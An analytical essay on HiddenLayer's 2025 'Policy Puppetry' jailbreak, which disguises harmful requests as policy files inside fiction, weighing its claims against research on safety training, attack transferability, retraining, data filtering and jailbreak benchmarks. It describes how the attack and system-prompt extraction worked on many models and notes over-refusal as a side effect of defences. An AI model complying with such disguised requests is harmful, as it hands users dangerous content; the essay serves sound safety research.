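# What HiddenLayer's Policy Puppetry report implies about the robustness of AI safety training

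## Safety training before April 2025 and what HiddenLayer tested

Policy Puppetry is a technique for getting harmful answers from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer published it on 24 April 2025 and reported that it worked on all 21 models they tried. It is a kind of jailbreak, an input written to make a model give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. That training, called safety training, follows the model's main training run. HiddenLayer's researchers concluded that safety training alone is not enough. Whether their result supports that conclusion depends partly on what developers expected of the training and partly on what the researchers measured.

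### How a model learns to refuse

Every such model starts with pretraining, in which it processes an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). A pretrained model can continue almost any kind of text, including dangerous instructions, because pretraining doesn't reward it for declining. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) traced much of the bad behaviour of large models to the mismatch between predicting the next token of a web page and following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely".

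Their remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly. Ouyang and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, did it in three steps. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked alternative answers to the same prompt, and the team used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. In the last step, the language model produced answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to score higher. The contractors preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The model did not yet refuse much. The team wrote that perhaps its greatest limitation was that it usually did what the user asked, even where that could lead to real harm.

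Models learned to refuse harmful requests when people compared replies for harmfulness as well as helpfulness. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers try to provoke an Anthropic model into harmful replies and pick the more harmful of two replies at each turn. They used those choices, along with separate ratings of helpfulness, to train an assistant that stayed helpful and did far less harm. But they wrote that they had "essentially focused on the average-case behavior" of their models and had not addressed the worst case, which matters for security because an attacker needs only one input that works. They also worried that the training might align a model only "on the surface".

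Two months before HiddenLayer's report, the largest AI developer had already published results showing that its models almost always responded safely to plain harmful requests, but that known jailbreaks often beat two of its current models. The results appear in the system card for GPT-4.5, a document describing the model's safety tests, which OpenAI (2025) published in February. On a standard set of plain harmful requests, GPT-4o gave a safe answer 98% of the time, and GPT-4.5 and o1 did so 99% of the time. OpenAI also ran StrongREJECT, an academic benchmark of known jailbreaks, and scored each model against only the most effective tenth of the techniques for each request. On this test, where higher scores are safer, GPT-4o scored 0.37 out of 1, GPT-4.5 scored 0.34 and o1 scored 0.87.

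A second line of work addressed whose instructions a model should follow. A chatbot's input combines the developer's standing instructions (the system message), the user's messages and, often, material from web searches or other tools. Models tended to give an instruction the same weight wherever it came from. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything a tool returns. In the training examples, the model followed lower-ranked instructions if they were compatible with higher-ranked ones. If they conflicted, it answered as it would have without seeing the lower-ranked instruction, or refused if there was no other way to proceed.

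Wallace and colleagues kept jailbreaks out of the training data to see whether the training would generalize to them, and robustness to jailbreaks still rose by more than 30%. They wrote that their models were "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks" and observed that a jailbreak often does not conflict with any earlier instruction. This limits what ranking instructions can do, because a user can ask for something dangerous without contradicting any instruction if the application's developer never mentioned the subject.

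OpenAI adopted the method anyway, and by February 2025 had applied it to GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5. In the system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) reported that the model obeyed the higher-ranked message in 78 to 80% of test conflicts, compared with 68 to 74% for GPT-4o at the time. This was an improvement, but o1 still failed in about one conflict in five. The approach has advanced little since then. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) credits the 2024 work as the first training-based response to the problem and finds no published training method that goes beyond three or four levels.

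The newest method at the time was deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. OpenAI acknowledged in *Deliberative alignment* (2024) that, despite extensive safety training, models still complied with malicious requests and could be jailbroken. It attributed this to models having to answer instantly and having to infer the rules from labelled examples, since RLHF uses the rules only to produce the labels and never shows them to the model. Deliberative alignment was designed for reasoning models such as o1, which write out a chain of thought before replying. OpenAI gave such a model the relevant safety rules and collected its reasoning and answers. It then removed the rules from the record and trained the model on the rest, so that the model learned to recall the rules unprompted. Finally, it trained the model by reinforcement learning,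 using a reward model that could read the rules.

Expectations for this training were higher. OpenAI called o1 and its relatives its "most robust models to date" and reported that the training carried over well to situations unlike those in the training data. A model that works out what a request means should be harder to fool by disguising the request. In one example OpenAI published, o1 decodes a disguised request for help in evading the police, recognises the trick and declines. The benchmark scores gave some support, but it was uneven. The smaller o3-mini reached only 0.73 on StrongREJECT, according to its system card (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI has since changed its approach again. According to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*, it trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with "safe-completion" in place of refusal-based training.

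### What HiddenLayer reported

Chris Sestito, Tanner Burns and James Ballard founded HiddenLayer to protect machine learning models from attack, and it launched with $6 million in seed funding, according to SecurityWeek's *Startup raises $6M to develop machine learning detection and response (MLDR) platform*. Four of its researchers, Conor McCauley, Kenneth Yeung, Jason Martin and Kasimir Schulz (2025), wrote the April report, *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs*. In the attack it describes, the attacker reformats a harmful request to look like a policy file, the kind of structured text that configures software, and places it inside a piece of fiction. According to McCauley in TechSpective's *One Prompt Can Bypass Every Major LLM's Safeguards* (2025), the team found a prompt that seemed extremely effective against GPT-4o, then was surprised to discover that it worked on practically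 all the other models.

HiddenLayer claims that the technique is universal, meaning that it gets one model to produce many kinds of harmful content, and transferable, meaning that it works on many different models. HiddenLayer also calls it the "first post-instruction hierarchy alignment bypass" to work against almost all frontier models.

The third claim depends heavily on the qualifier "post-instruction hierarchy". Andy Zou and colleagues had published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* in 2023, and Wallace and colleagues cite it, so neither universality nor transferability was new. The qualifier could mean that the technique appeared after the instruction hierarchy did, or that it defeats models trained on the hierarchy. The system cards support the second, stronger reading for the OpenAI models. McCauley and colleagues do not show which of the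 other seven providers' models had any such training, so the weaker reading is safer for those. HiddenLayer repeated the claim in a companion post, for "nearly all" major models, and SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack* repeated it in the company's own words.

The results fill one table, with a single entry for each model. Rearranged by provider, it comes to this:

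| Provider | Effective | Effective after adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 Preview, GPT-4.1 | o1, o3-mini |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview |
| Microsoft | Copilot | |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick | |
| DeepSeek | V3, R1 | |
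| Qwen | Qwen2.5 72B | |
| Mistral | Mixtral 8x22B | |

HiddenLayer marked its attack as effective on 18 models and as effective only after adjustments on three. The spread across eight providers is more impressive than the total of 21, because eleven of the models come from OpenAI and Meta, and models from one maker tend to share training methods. OpenAI, for instance, described the conventional part of GPT-4.5's training as similar to GPT-4o's.

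The three exceptions are all reasoning models, which McCauley and colleagues said seemed better aligned and "slightly more resilient". They called the adjustments minor, although elsewhere in the report they described the wording for these models as a good deal more complex. They also adapted the technique to extract system messages from many leading models, but this version did not work on the more advanced reasoning models. Both observations fit what OpenAI had hoped for from deliberative alignment, the method it used to train o1 and o3-mini. Yet DeepSeek R1 also reasons before it answers, and it has a plain "yes", so reasoning alone does not seem to explain the resilience. Reasoning about safety rules may have helped, but two OpenAI models and one from Google are too few to settle that, and the technique eventually worked on all three.

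### What a "yes" can establish

McCauley and colleagues do not state how many times they tried each model or how often they succeeded. Without those numbers, a "yes" in their table does not distinguish an input that usually works from one that rarely works but was tried many times. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same input can fail on one try and work on the next. If an input succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An input that works 95% of the time has a 95% chance of success on the first try, and an input that works only 5% of the time has about the same chance of producing at least one success in 60 tries.

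OpenAI's own testing shows how much information such an entry can leave out. In early 2025, OpenAI entered a near-final version of o3-mini in public jailbreaking contests run by the company Gray Swan. It reported average attack success rates (the share of attempts that counted as producing harmful output) of 1.9% for o1, 3.6% for o3-mini, 3.7% for o1-mini and 4.0% for GPT-4o. These rates average good and bad attempts by many people, so they don't estimate how well HiddenLayer's prompt works. But a tester who recorded only whether an attack ever succeeded would have given all four models a "yes".

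Showing that a bypass exists can matter even without a measured success rate. If the content is dangerous enough, even a 5% success rate is a serious problem, because an attacker can keep trying. A single confirmed failure also disproves the claim that safety training makes a model refuse "under any circumstances", which is how the report describes the aim of the training. The developers' own papers had not promised that much. But a confirmed bypass is not enough to rank models or training methods, or to tell whether safety training stops most attempts or hardly any. HiddenLayer makes one comparison of effectiveness, calling a shortened prompt "practically as effective" as the original, but publishes no success rates for either.

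The report also gives no rule for deciding when an answer counts as harmful. In the Gray Swan contest, an attack succeeded only if the answer triggered OpenAI's moderation tool and also passed a second classifier, which looked for complete, actionable steps or for harmful content. Without such a rule, a "yes" might mean detailed and accurate instructions or a vague passage that merely sounds forbidden. The report shows example outputs for seven of the models and only a table entry for each of the other fourteen.

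The report also doesn't show how the models responded to the same requests without the Policy Puppetry template. Other tests found that OpenAI's models refused close to 99% of plain harmful requests, so a harmful answer from GPT-4o is good evidence that the template had an effect. The report gives no comparison for the other providers' models. If one of them would have answered the plain request anyway, its answer shows weak safety training rather than a bypass.

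The design also leaves it unclear which part of the universal prompt made it effective. HiddenLayer says that the fictional framing was already well known and that the policy format was its own contribution, but the prompt combines the two, and HiddenLayer reports no test of either alone on the 21 models. The closest evidence is a separate demonstration in which the policy format, without the fiction, got a test chatbot to give medical advice that its developer's instructions prohibited. This is fair evidence of a weakness in the instruction hierarchy, which is meant to stop users from overriding developers. It is much weaker evidence about requests for weapons or drugs, which models are trained to refuse even without a developer's instructions.

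An attack can transfer to other models but work less well on them. OpenAI assembled a set of attacks against o3-mini and later ran the same set on other models. According to OpenAI, o3-mini answered safely only 26% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-4o, 51% for GPT-4.5 and 63% for o1. HiddenLayer first developed its prompt on GPT-4o, so the prompt may well have been less effective on some of the other 20 models, and a column of "yes" entries would not show the difference.

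## The argument of April 2025 that safety training generalizes poorly

McCauley and colleagues took the success of their attack as evidence that something is wrong with the way developers train models. They started from the premise that developers train all major models to refuse requests for harmful content, even when users make the request indirectly, as a hypothetical or as fiction. Yet changing the form of the request got harmful answers from the models of eight companies, across different architectures and approaches to safety training. They reasoned that a mistake in one product could not explain this, so the fault must lie in what the products share, which they took to be the data and methods used in training.

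A machine learning model generalizes when what it learned from its training examples carries over to inputs unlike them. McCauley and colleagues never write that safety training generalizes poorly, but this is a natural reading of their report, because a model that refuses a plain request and grants the same request in another form has learned to refuse only some forms of it. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking in general as "a failure of invariance", in which the harmful intent stays the same but a change in surface form changes the answer.

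HiddenLayer's staff gave more than one account of the cause. The joint report blames both "inherent flaws in solely relying on RLHF" and a "systemic weakness" in how developers train many models on instruction or policy-related data. Jason Martin, the company's director of adversarial research, told TechSpective that the vulnerability was "rooted deep in the model's training data". McCauley gave no cause in his quoted remark. He was surprised that the prompt transferred so widely, which suggests that the team explained the transfer only after seeing it.

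The fix depends on which explanation is right. If the weakness comes from pretraining text, developers would have to change pretraining, but if it comes from gaps in the safety training examples, they could add the missing examples. McCauley and colleagues don't report examining any model's training data, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Two ways for safety training to fail

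In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt had already proposed that jailbreaks work by exploiting two weaknesses, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and some inputs make these goals conflict. For example, a developer might train a cooking assistant to respect any word limit and to add an allergy warning to every recipe with nuts. If a user asks for a walnut cake recipe in exactly twelve words, the warning doesn't fit. The assistant must break one of the two rules, and the user's wording influences which one.

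Mismatched generalization happens because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. Suppose the developer of the cooking assistant wrote all the examples of allergy warnings in English, and a user asks for the same cake in Welsh. The assistant can write the recipe because its pretraining included Welsh text, but it leaves out the warning because nothing in its later training connected warnings with Welsh.

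Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not cure either weakness. The form of RLHF that Ouyang and colleagues used for GPT-3 maximizes, roughly,

reward − *β* × (drift from the starting model) + *γ* × (skill at predicting pretraining text),

where *β* and *γ* are weights that the developer sets. Only the reward can favour a refusal. The other two terms hold the model close to its earlier behaviour, so the training trades safety against that behaviour whatever the model's size. Mismatched generalization can even get worse with size. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not make sense of one kind of encoded request, whereas GPT-4 could read it and sometimes gave a harmful answer.

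Wei and colleagues' experiments had controls that HiddenLayer's report lacks. They tried 30 methods on 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' safety testing. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3% of the unaltered requests, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 gave none. The most effective single method raised the rate to 94% for GPT-4 and 84% for Claude, and for every request at least one method worked on each model. When they reversed the instructions in one attack built on competing objectives, its success rate on GPT-4 fell from 25% to zero, which is good evidence that the attack depended on those instructions. But they could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained the models, and they called their confirmation of the two hypotheses indirect.

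Policy Puppetry could exploit mismatched generalization, because pretraining text contains many configuration files but safety training probably contains few harmful requests that look like one. It could also exploit competing objectives, because a model trained to follow instructions may follow text that looks like a set of rules. The effect of the fictional framing is harder to attribute to a gap in the training examples, because according to McCauley and colleagues, developers already train models to refuse harmful requests framed as fiction.

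### Whether a shared failure has a shared cause

A shared cause would produce the pattern in HiddenLayer's table, but so could separate weaknesses. The prompt combined several techniques, and Wei and colleagues found that combinations of simple attacks were the most effective. Different parts of the prompt may have worked on different companies' models.

Even if there is a single cause, it may not be the safety training. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and traced jailbreak transfer to similarity in how models represent text internally. They gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded, for every prompt, the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. They measured the similarity of two models as the number of these pairings found in both, divided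 by the number found in either. They then ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model, ten times each. When two models were highly similar, an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other well.

To test whether similarity between models causes jailbreaks to transfer, Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. The two became more similar, and strong jailbreaks against the imitator then worked better on the model it imitated. The researchers concluded that jailbreaks succeed "not merely" because safety training fails to generalize, but because of a deeper flaw in the representations. Similarity can't be the whole explanation, because some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses. It is still a serious alternative to HiddenLayer's explanation, because models that learn from much the same text could share a weakness however their developers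 train them to refuse. Neither explanation supports relying on safety training alone, and Angell and colleagues also recommended safeguards outside the model.

The phrase "solely relying on RLHF" poorly describes how developers trained the models in the table. According to Wei and colleagues, the usual methods for models such as GPT-4 and Claude already combined human preferences with feedback from other AI models in 2023. OpenAI trained o1 with deliberative alignment, which needs no human-labelled answers. McCauley and colleagues report that the attack transfers across "alignment approaches". If it does, the weakness is not specific to RLHF, and their criticism should be broader.

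The three reasoning models resisted more than the others, which also suggests that the training method matters. If the weakness came entirely from pretraining text that all 21 models shared, later training should have made little difference. The extra resistance was too slight to show that better training would remove the weakness, but it is some evidence that not all kinds of safety training are equally weak.

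### Whether developers can patch it

McCauley and colleagues called the weakness "difficult to patch". Kristin Sestito (2025) gave two reasons in *Universal Bypass Discovery*, HiddenLayer's companion post. She wrote that retraining a model to resist the attack often has a "whack-a-mole" effect, in which suppressing one trick enables another, and can make the model worse at legitimate tasks. Developers can also try to filter the responsible material out of the training data, but she said this had "proven infeasible" for other kinds of undesirable content. She cited no studies for either point.

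Earlier evidence supported her view of retraining. Wei and colleagues found signs that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. Every role-play attack they tried on it failed, but other kinds of attack still worked.

Later work is more favourable to retraining. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) took harmful requests that a model refused in plain form but answered inside a jailbreak. They trained the model to respond to the jailbreak version as it had to the plain one. In a second method, they trained the model's internal activity, instead of its answers, to match across the two versions. The results below are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning switched off.

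| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jailbreaks that succeeded: ClearHarm | Jailbreaks that succeeded: WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered: XSTest | Harmless requests answered: WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Trained on matching answers | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Trained on matching activity | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

The tests mixed kinds of jailbreak used in the model's training with new kinds, so they only partly measure generalization. Even so, suppressing one trick would not explain a fall from 67.8% to 2.9%. The right-hand columns support Sestito's other warning, since the method that stopped the most jailbreaks also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. Those requests looked harmful, so the increase in refusals would be smaller in ordinary use. Irpan and colleagues expected that adding examples of such requests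 to the training would reduce these refusals, but did not try this.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) reports broader protection with smaller side effects. The OpenAI team retrained GPT-5-Mini to respect the instruction hierarchy, using simple tasks such as keeping a password secret while a second model generated new attacks. They left jailbreaks out of the training tasks because a program can't grade them objectively. When human testers adapted their attacks to the model, the share it withstood rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Its rate of unsafe behaviour when its instructions included a safety policy fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Scores on science and mathematics tests held steady, but its win rate against o1 in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%.

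The whack-a-mole picture doesn't predict this result, because the protection extended to attacks and tasks that were not in the training. One of the unfamiliar attacks presented a user's text as a higher-ranking message, which is similar to disguising a request as a policy file. The human testers still succeeded about one time in eight. Retraining can evidently reduce this kind of weakness considerably, but nobody has shown that it can eliminate it.

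Sestito's claim about filtering has held up less well. In *Deep Ignorance*, four months after her post, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. They flagged documents with a list of keywords and, in one version, had a small classifier recheck some of them. The screening took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The filtered models did poorly on questions about biological threats but performed as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered data. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by training on up to 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times as well as models protected after pretraining.

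Other work from 2026 supports the same conclusion. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Rathi and Radford, which tested models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering removed more of the unwanted ability from the larger ones. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text and also actively suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. Training their 1-billion-parameter model to match an unfiltered one then took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. All these models are small by commercial standards, but given these results, "infeasible" is too strong a word.

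Filtering leaves a model with less to disclose if Policy Puppetry succeeds, but it does not repair the weakness that the attack exploits. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Filtering out specialist biology would do nothing about a request to encourage self-harm, which requires no specialist knowledge. Sestito may also have meant the policy-like text that HiddenLayer blames for the weakness. Removing that text would probably make a model worse at programming, which often involves reading and writing configuration files. Her pessimism is reasonable on this narrower point, though none of these studies tested it.

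### Whether models can monitor themselves

McCauley and colleagues concluded that language models are "incapable of truly self-monitoring for dangerous content", and their argument that a flaw in training creates a need for outside tools depends on this claim. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that models monitor themselves unreliably, because they miss some disguised requests. Three reasoning models withstood the unadjusted prompt, which is hard to reconcile with a general incapacity.

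In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for self-monitoring inside the models. They averaged a model's internal activity over 300 harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space, and activity further along it marks a prompt as harmful. A similar calculation gave a separate direction for refusing. Successful jailbreaks weakened the harmfulness signal, the refusal signal or both while the model processed the prompt. A persona-based attack, for instance, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact.

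The harmfulness signal came back once the model began to write its answer, strongly for two of the three attacks and more weakly for the third, but too late to stop the answer. These models therefore had the information they needed to monitor themselves, but it did not lead to a refusal. Chua and colleagues worked mainly with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and did not test Policy Puppetry. But they found the same directions in larger models, including Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, both of which appear in HiddenLayer's table. After they trained the two small models so that either signal would set off the other, jailbreaks succeeded less than a quarter as often.

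## Tests of the argument from April 2025 to October 2026

A model's refusal of the Policy Puppetry template is weak evidence against the argument of April 2025. A developer can block a published template by adding it to the training data without extending safety training to other forms of request that its examples left out. A model that refuses every copy of the template may therefore still comply with an attack its developer has never seen.

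### Attempts to repeat the result

Readers of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, made the earliest attempts, with mixed results. In the 2025 thread *The Policy Puppetry Prompt*, one reader tried the prompt on DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3 and several locally run models without success, and guessed that HiddenLayer was lying or that the developers had already patched the flaw. Another reader got it to work on DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet through OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models. Two more readers failed to get it to work with Claude and Copilot.

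These are anecdotes, and the successes are weaker than they look. The reader who reported them posted text that the models presented as their own system messages, not harmful content. The Claude text changed a little on each try, which suggests the model made it up. A more interesting finding, which one reader mentioned in passing, is that the search engine Perplexity answered the question without any of the special prompts. HiddenLayer's report did not compare responses with and without the prompts.

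*Strong but Brittle* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared plain harmful requests with requests in HiddenLayer's template on OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and reported the success rates that HiddenLayer never published. The template was a baseline for the paper's own attacks. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download, with deliberative alignment and released it in August 2025. The model answered almost no plain requests. With the template, the attack success rate was 1.43%, 1.77%, 2.95% and 6.25% on four sets of harmful requests, but 28.50% on a fifth, HarmBench. The paper's text says the template's results are below 10%, but its own table contradicts this. The larger gpt-oss-120b shows the same jump, to 28.88% on HarmBench.

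The HarmBench figure probably overstates the danger. Chen and colleagues averaged four automatic measures of success, one of which only looks for words of refusal. If that measure counted every answer as a success and the other three counted none, the average would still be 25%. Chen and colleagues also scored how specific and harmful each answer was, from 0% for a refusal to 100%, and the template averaged 11.77% on HarmBench.

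Three other open models did worse on this harm score. The template averaged about 22 to 33% on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 16 to 24% on Phi-4-reasoning-plus and 38 to 41% on a small Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek R1. The main results don't include scores for plain requests to these three models, so weak safety training could account for part of the difference.

All of these models reason before they answer, and none was among the 21 that HiddenLayer tested. Chen and colleagues therefore tested whether the template transfers to new models rather than strictly repeating the original experiment. It transferred in the sense that every model gave some harmful answers. The results may understate the threat because the template was fixed, whereas HiddenLayer had needed to adjust the wording for three reasoning models.

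Within months, the template had become a weak attack on gpt-oss-20b, though it still sometimes worked. But the best of Chen and colleagues' own attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against the same model. OpenAI may have trained gpt-oss on something like Policy Puppetry, or deliberative alignment may have handled it without such training. In either case, the model's near-perfect record on plain requests was a poor predictor of how it would respond to unfamiliar ones.

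### How much protection models lose

Testing one model with a few attacks can't show how safety training fares in general. The best evidence on that comes from *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), produced by a consortium that maintains shared tests for AI systems. Its researchers put 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards, to eight open-weight systems, first in plain form and then reworked using known jailbreaks. They used twelve attacks but dropped one from the analysis because their automatic judge could not handle the answers.

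For most hazards, an answer counted as unsafe if it endorsed the harmful behaviour, complied as though the request were routine, or gave help that someone could act on. By this standard 11.08% of answers to plain requests were unsafe, and 18.65% of answers under attack. The benchmark expresses the difference as a resilience gap, the fall in a system's rate of safe answers when jailbreaks replace plain requests:

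resilience gap = 88.92% − 81.35% = 7.57 percentage points.

A loss of 7.57 points sounds modest. Put the other way round, unsafe answers became about two-thirds more common.

Both rates come from requests the team selected for the test, so neither describes ordinary use. The team screened about 12,000 candidates on twelve models and kept only those that had drawn an unsafe answer from at least two. From these it took those that the most models had handled safely, and two reviewers then picked requests that were short, clear and easy to rework. This selection helps explain why one plain request in nine got an unsafe answer, while OpenAI's models had failed on only 1 or 2% of plain requests in the company's own tests.

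The average also hides a pattern that bears more directly on HiddenLayer's argument.

| Hazard | Unsafe answers, plain requests | Unsafe answers, under attack | Resilience gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

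When users asked plainly, the systems gave unsafe answers far more often on some subjects than on others. For violent crime, only 1.56% of answers were unsafe, or three out of 192. Under attack, most of that difference disappeared, and the rates for all eleven hazards ranged from 14.78% to 22.66%. Maple and colleagues infer that the systems no longer recognised the request once an attack had changed its form. This is close to what follows from McCauley and colleagues' argument that models learn to refuse a dangerous request in certain forms and not in others. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, however, because a system that already answers a fifth of plain requests unsafely has less room to get worse.

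The rate of unsafe answers also depended on the type of attack. Role-play and templates drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and wrappers and schemas, which put a request inside a structured format, did so 32.8% of the time. Encodings, direct attempts to override instructions and small alterations to the text succeeded only 12.0 to 14.9% of the time. Policy Puppetry combines the two most effective types, a fictional setting and a structured format. MLCommons keeps its attacks secret so that developers can't train against them, which means outsiders can't tell whether Policy Puppetry was one of them. The result still vindicates HiddenLayer's choice of weakness, because fiction and structured formats were still the most effective attacks on open-weight systems more than a year after its report.

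The low rates for encodings are harder to interpret. A model that can't decode a request gives a harmless answer, which the benchmark counts as safe. If that happened here, as it did with GPT-3.5 Turbo in Wei and colleagues' tests, a more capable model with the same safety training might do worse.

### Systems that did better under attack

The three smaller systems, with no more than 31 billion parameters, lost about 21 points on average. The five larger ones averaged a loss of roughly zero, if all eight systems count equally towards the overall gap of 7.57 points. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b lost 3.3 points, while Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests.

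Wei and colleagues had argued that scale would not solve the problem, and these data don't show otherwise. Gemma 4 31B is almost exactly on the line between small and large systems, and counting it as small would have lowered the small systems' average loss to below 16 points. Maple and colleagues also used Qwen2.5 7B, one of the three small systems, to help choose the most effective settings for their attacks, and one attack used it to write the prompts. They acknowledge that its gap may be too high for this reason, and they call the difference between small and large systems preliminary.

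They offer several explanations for the negative gaps and say their results cannot distinguish between them. The systems may be genuinely robust, or they may have failed to understand some of the reworked requests. The judge may have failed to understand some of the answers. A system may also have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever the request inside it.

That last possibility matters most for the argument of April 2025. A system that reacts to the look of a jailbreak can refuse a disguised harmful request that it would have granted in plain words, which would produce this odd result. It would also do well on a benchmark built from known techniques, but it would protect only against familiar disguises. It might refuse harmless requests that resemble one, such as a programmer's question about a configuration file. Putting harmless requests into jailbreak form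 would show whether this is happening. Maple and colleagues say they may test for it in future work.

In an earlier version of the benchmark, from October 2025, the gap for text systems was 19.8 points. MLCommons changed the systems, requests, attacks and judge between the two versions, so the fall to 7.57 is not evidence that models improved in a year.

### How judging changes the answer

All these percentages depend on how a person or, more often, a program decides which answers are harmful. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the choice of judging method affects the results. They ran eight existing attacks against Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 harmful requests, and judged the answers in three ways. Keyword matching counted an answer as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. A fine-tuned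 classifier, trained on human preferences between answers, gave each answer a risk score. Qwen3-30B graded answers by StrongREJECT's written criteria, which cover whether the answer refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Fine-tuned classifier | Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
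| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| Plain requests | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Depending on which of the three procedures was used, the same attacks on the same models succeeded two times in three, one in five, or about one in four. Translating requests into languages with little training data was the most successful of the eight attacks by two of the procedures and the least successful by the third. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's final answers to this attack and found that in 31 the model had only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or giving any help.

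No procedure was consistently the strictest. Among 150 answers to fictional scenarios, the classifier found no successes, while Qwen3-30B found 56. This disagreement complicates any assessment of Policy Puppetry, which also relies on fiction and for which HiddenLayer gave no rule for judging answers. Nguyen and colleagues did not check their judges against human labels, so they can show that the procedures disagree but not which one is right. Their models are also small, and two of the three date from 2023.

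*JailMeter* (2026) compared eight judging methods against reference labels on one set of answers. HarmBench's method agreed with the labels 79.7% of the time, but only 52.7% of the answers it counted as successful jailbreaks were labeled successful. The standard was strict, since a successful answer had to be complete and show that the model understood the malicious intent. Even so, a judge of this kind would overstate how effective many attacks are.

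The MLCommons judge has the same tendency. When Maple and colleagues compared it with human labels, it had passed 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. These error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have called at least 37.9% of answers unsafe, and it called only 18.65% unsafe even under attack. The answers used for the comparison were presumably harder to judge than the rest. The size of the error in the main results is therefore unknown, and there is no simple way to correct for it.

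A judge that is equally unreliable on plain and reworked requests makes the resilience gap look smaller than it is, and cannot produce a gap where none exists. But a judge that makes more false alarms under attack could exaggerate the gap. Maple and colleagues found that answers to jailbreaks are harder to judge, for people as well as programs, so some of the 7.57 points could come from judge error. The gap of about 21 points for the small systems is harder to attribute to the judge.

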